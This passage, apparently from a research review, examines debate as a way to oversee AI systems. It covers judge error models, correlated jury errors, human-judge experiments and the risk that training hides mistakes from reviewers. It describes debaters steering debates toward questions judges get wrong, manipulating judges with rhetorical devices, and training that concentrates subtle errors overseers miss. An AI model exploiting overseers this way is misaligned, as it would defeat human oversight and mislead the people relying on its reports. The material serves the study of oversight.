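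An obfuscated argument needs no weakness in the judge, who would accept a correction at once if anyone could supply it. A perturbed image, by contrast, exploits something about the viewer, and an opponent with the original photograph could find every changed pixel by subtracting one image from the other. Searching for obfuscated arguments wouldn't require a surrogate model of human judgment, so even proof that people are immune to adversarial images would not rule them out. Researchers have since proposed a protocol, mentioned in Carro and colleagues' review of the field, that is meant to reduce the problem, but the evidence so far is theoretical.

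### Wrong on a small share of questions

Bob may also find the flaw and lose anyway, because the judge answers the final question wrongly. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, looks for a version of debate that tolerates *systematic errors*, mistakes that judges make predictably on certain questions, so that asking again doesn't remove them. He assumes that these errors are rare but that nobody has a list of them:

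$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}\big[\text{the judge is wrong about } x\big] \;\le\; \varepsilon_J$$

Here μ is the probability distribution over questions, and $\varepsilon_J$ is the largest share of questions that judges get wrong. Irving writes $\varepsilon_J$ as ε, but it is unrelated to the perturbation size ε in the image attacks.

In his protocol, Alice tries to establish a statement and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may mark up to a fraction $\varepsilon_J$ of the questions in advance and replace the judge's answers to them with any answers he likes. If the judge errs on no more than that fraction, Bob can mark exactly those questions, so Alice can't win with a falsehood that depends on the judge's mistakes.

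The protection has a drawback, because Bob can also replace correct answers. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and $\varepsilon_J$ is 1 per cent, so he may replace the answers to 10. If Alice's true statement depends on three of the answers, he can defeat her by replacing one. He can't if 200 answers independently support her statement and any 150 of them are enough. When the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins only if her argument would survive errors on any share $\varepsilon_J$ of the questions. Irving isn't sure how much of this holds for debaters with limited computing power.

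A complete list of marked questions could be impossibly long. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate and asking it about each question separately. Sampling questions from μ would show whether Cliff rejects too many. Cliff would have to work out in advance a great deal about where judges go wrong, which Irving admits could be very hard.

### Where the questions come from

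The protection an opposing debater gives the judge depends on whether μ describes the questions that people ordinarily receive or the questions on which trained debates end. These may be very different, because training rewards a debater for steering the debate towards questions that the judge answers in its favour.

A small example shows the effect. Suppose 1 per cent of ordinary questions concern a type of statistical evidence that judges get wrong 90 per cent of the time, and that they get other questions wrong only 0.2 per cent of the time. Their overall error rate is

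$$0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.002 \approx 0.011$$

or about 1.1 per cent. Now suppose that half of the questions in trained debates concern this kind of evidence:

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.002 \approx 0.45$$

The same judges are now wrong 45 per cent of the time. Debaters can cause this without a theory of human error. If a debater can argue a case in 100 different ways, each ending on a random ordinary question, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one ends in the weak area. A training process that keeps winning arguments will tend to find one that does.

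Bob's right to overrule the judge has a different effect under each reading of μ. If he may overrule the judge on 1.1 per cent of the questions in trained debates, he can't correct mistakes on 45 per cent of them, and Alice can win with a falsehood. If he may overrule the judge on 1.1 per cent of ordinary questions, he can cover every question in the area where the judge is weak. But half of the questions in the debate now fall in that area, so he can also overrule half of the judge's answers and stop Alice from establishing truths. Irving accepts that a low error rate on ordinary questions does not make debate safe. He notes that the questions in trained debates are at least easy to observe, whereas the ordinary distribution may be unknown, but the limit on the judge's errors is an assumption in both cases.

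Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, raised two objections under Irving's post. The first is that nobody can measure $\varepsilon_J$ on questions without known answers to compare with the judge's. Irving replied that teams with more time and expertise can sometimes provide better answers, which would give a partial check if μ is known. Otherwise, he would raise $\varepsilon_J$ until debate stopped making useful progress and then lower it a little. This would base the value on whether debate remains useful instead of on how often judges err, and Irving says the option "isn't amazing".

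Dai's second objection is that few true statements may survive Bob's interventions. He imagines a judge who always knows whether a computer program will eventually stop, and a debate about one program. The judge's answers about that program and others relevant to it make up a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so Bob can overrule all of them and stay within his allowance. The example requires Bob to choose after seeing the question, and Dai asked whether he does. Irving didn't address this in his reply, but in his post the question comes before the copy of Bob, so the objection seems to apply.

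Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, argued that a useful model would have to distinguish the fairly random mistakes of tired judges from the mistakes of manipulated judges, which go in a chosen direction. When a judge is being manipulated, the error rate partly depends on the debaters, so researchers can't measure it once and treat it as fixed.

### Asking more judges

A more familiar remedy is to let several people judge each debate, and Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote as one way to deal with biased judges. If each of $n$ judges gives a certain answer with probability $p$, independently of the others, and $n$ is odd, the probability that the majority gives it is

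$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^{k} (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Majority voting can help an attacker or a defender. People followed the smallest image perturbations 52 per cent of the time, and at that rate a majority of 1,001 independent viewers would follow the perturbation about 90 per cent of the time. On an evenly balanced question, voting therefore turns a slight individual bias into a fairly reliable outcome. By contrast, people with no time limit gave the wrong answer for only 13.5 per cent of the adversarial cats and dogs. If their errors were independent, a majority of 11 would be wrong about 0.15 per cent of the time.

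The second result collapses if people tend to be wrong about the same pictures. An average error rate of 13.5 per cent can arise in different ways:

| How the errors arise | One viewer wrong | Majority of 11 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Every picture misleads each viewer with a probability of 13.5 per cent | 13.5 per cent | 0.15 per cent |
| A tenth of the pictures mislead 90 per cent of viewers, and the rest mislead 5 per cent | 13.5 per cent | 10 per cent |
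| The same 13.5 per cent of the pictures mislead everyone | 13.5 per cent | 13.5 per cent |

In the mixed case, adding more viewers hardly helps. An attacker who finds the bad tenth of the pictures and shows only those fools a single viewer 90 per cent of the time and a majority of 11 about 99.97 per cent of the time. Voting makes the targeted attack more reliable because the majority outvotes the viewers whose lapses sometimes lead them to the right answer.

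Juries of language models behave much more like the lower rows of the table than the top row. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated how strongly errors correlate in juries made of copies of one model, where 1 means the jurors always fail together. Juries of one model scored between 0.944 and 0.972 on one test set, and juries of another scored between 0.664 and 0.706. Mixing different models did not make their errors independent. *SLMJury* (2026) tried all ten three-member juries from five models, and the best jury was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

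People differ from one another more than copies of a model do, but they share many reactions. On the optimised pictures that Reznik and colleagues used, the majority answer of nine people predicted a tenth person's choice about 85 per cent of the time. No comparable measurement exists for optimised arguments, so nobody knows how large a jury would have to be to be useful, or whether adding people would help at all.

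### Debates with human judges

Most experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one adviser argues for an answer and the judge can ask questions. The results mostly favour debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges were wrong in 22 per cent of consultancies and 12 per cent of debates, across 953 verdicts. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people judged COVID-19 claims more accurately with debate than with a single adviser, even when they already held strong opinions.

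The remaining mistakes were mostly ordinary. In the 2024 experiment, most wrong verdicts in debates happened because the honest side chose poor quotations from its source. Some judges in consultancies went along with an adviser who had offered no plausible evidence for a wrong answer, but the analysis recorded no such case in the debates. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), which used human debaters, reports that judges often stopped too early, sometimes straight after changing their minds, and suggests making them wait for another round. Better debaters or stricter rules might prevent many of these failures to use the opponent well.

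Carro and colleagues note that selecting debaters for persuasiveness improved the judges' results in the setting of the 2024 experiment, so optimisation doesn't always make those results worse. When both sides become more persuasive, the side arguing for the truth may gain more. But that selection was mild compared with training a debater against its judge for a long time.

The comparison with consultancy also overstates debate's advantage. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes, the experimenters assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who trusted it could do no better than chance. A real AI adviser would usually argue for the answer it believes, and would often be right. In several of the successful experiments, the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not read. Without that advantage, according to Carro and colleagues,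 debate does not consistently beat asking the judge without a debate.

Carro and colleagues avoided this advantage in their own experiments with 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known developments in science and technology, and each copy had three turns of at most 100 words. About half of the judges began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Accuracy on the specific question rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after one debate. After consultancy it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

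This is an improvement, but judges were still wrong more than two times in five on questions with two possible answers. Judging by the percentages, about 92 people took part in this condition, too few to show that 57.6 per cent is better than guessing. Adding the judges from another condition, who had also read a debate, gave a somewhat more reliable figure of 61.3 per cent. Judges who were at least 85 per cent sure were right 75 per cent of the time, but they gave only about 28 per cent of the verdicts. A judge's confidence is therefore some guide to whether the verdict is right, at least before anyone trains debaters to make judges wrongly confident.

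In a small test on the same data, groups that voted after reading a debate were right 62.5 per cent of the time, or 65.3 per cent when votes were weighted by confidence. Both figures were nearly 20 points higher than before the debate, but most of that gain came from the debate itself, since individuals in much the same data had already reached 61.3 per cent. Letting people discuss the debate in groups added nothing. In panels made up of copies of one model, a lone juror with the right answer gave it up more often than a lone juror with the wrong answer corrected it. In mixed panels, the reverse was true.

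Liu and colleagues tested more directly whether a debater can exploit the judge when an opponent is present. Their 369 judges each read a debate about a detective story with a known culprit, and earned a bonus for naming the right person. One debater might use jargon, argue at greater length, include logical fallacies, or order its arguments to anchor the judge on an early impression. Verdicts moved towards that debater by 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent interval 2.9 to 14.2). If judges had otherwise split evenly, the presentation would have determined about 17 per cent of verdicts, compared with 4 per cent of choices for the faintest perturbations of the omelettes.

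However, the opponent in these debates could not respond to the manipulation. Liu and colleagues rewrote only the manipulated side's speeches, so the opponent's rebuttal answered the original versions, which the judge never saw. The experiment shows that having an opponent does not automatically cancel a rhetorical advantage, but it did not test an opponent who could point out the manipulation, for example by saying, "That is a false dilemma, because the gardener also had a key."

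Liu and colleagues also used a form of transfer, because they kept a manipulated debate only if it moved the verdict of at least one of six language models and moved no model's verdict the other way. Texts chosen for their effect on models therefore also affected people. But the experiment didn't compare them with texts that failed this screening, so the devices might have worked just as well on people without the screening. None of the four devices had a statistically significant effect alone.

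As AI systems improve, a fixed human judge may fall further behind them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a comparison of four oversight games. In that comparison, debate did best at a given gap in ability, but all four succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

### Research that confirms the first answer

A judge might also look for counterevidence without an opposing debater. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Confirmation Bias* with 106 people and 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave their own estimate. They then read an answer from GPT-4, which they had been told was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. The model was right on 75 per cent of the questions.

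After their research, participants were right about 74 per cent of the time, no better than if they had copied the model's answers. The half who had also received questions from the model to guide their research scored 73 per cent. Research made participants more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose less in those cases. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the model and had taken this as support.

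Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias. Some of it was reasonable, since a system that is right three-quarters of the time deserves some trust when a search turns up nothing. The participants' mistake was to treat a poor search as thorough. Experts judged only 39 per cent of the suggested research questions likely to lead a beginner to the right answer.

An honest opponent could have supplied the missing counterevidence, so the result is a reason to include one. An earlier experiment by the same team came closer to testing whether an opponent helps. People answered 69 per cent of questions correctly when they could talk to a weaker model, and 73 per cent when they also saw one short argument for each answer. The model alone got 75 per cent. Neither side could reply to the other, and Recchia and colleagues say that little can be learned about full debates from their results. They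 know of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method did better than judges who consulted a leading model that chose its own answer.

### Mistakes that survive review

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) combines the arguments about weak spots and shared errors. It considers a plan in which AI agents do safety research and people check it. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining ones are mostly those that reviewers miss, even if the agents don't intend to deceive anyone.

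Suppose reviewers catch 90 per cent of obvious mistakes and 10 per cent of subtle ones, and training removes nearly all the obvious ones:

| Stage | Obvious | Subtle | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90 | 10 | 82 | 18 |
| After training, with the subtle mistakes unchanged | 5 | 10 | 5.5 | 9.5 |
| After training, with the subtle mistakes doubled | 5 | 20 | 6.5 | 18.5 |

If the number of subtle mistakes stays the same, the work has improved and fewer errors get past the reviewers, so concentration alone is not harmful. But if training also doubles the subtle mistakes, about as many errors get through as before, while reviewers find 6.5 instead of 82 and would reasonably conclude that the work is much better. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, people accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained, which suggests that training can add subtle mistakes.

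Studies of debate could easily overlook such a change. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out that most of these studies record whether the judge reached the right verdict, not whether the judge found the real error. A judge who rejects a bad proof because of its clumsy style is therefore counted as a success, but might accept the same proof from a debater trained to present it in a better style. Their collection of flawed solutions, many with the errors marked by experts, would let researchers check the judge's reason as well as the verdict.

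With an opposing debater, a falsehood has to get past both the opponent and the judge. The opponent helps most when it notices things the judge doesn't. But Irving and colleagues would give both debaters the same network weights, so that neither is much stronger than the other, and Bowkis and colleagues warn that shared weights make AI systems' errors more alike. Bob may then miss a flaw that Alice doesn't notice in her own argument. Two different models would be a better safeguard against this, if developers can keep them evenly matched.

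Bowkis and colleagues also describe a mistake that an opponent can't trace to any single false statement. If ten independent research papers each double the odds that a system is safe, and the odds start at even, the remaining risk is about 0.1 per cent. But if all ten rest on one assumption about how the system works, which has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and the papers are worthless if it is, the risk is about 5 per cent. Bob can point out the shared assumption, but the judge still has to decide how likely it is to be wrong and how much of the evidence depends on it. Splitting the debate into smaller questions doesn't remove the need for that judgment, and experts may disagree about it.
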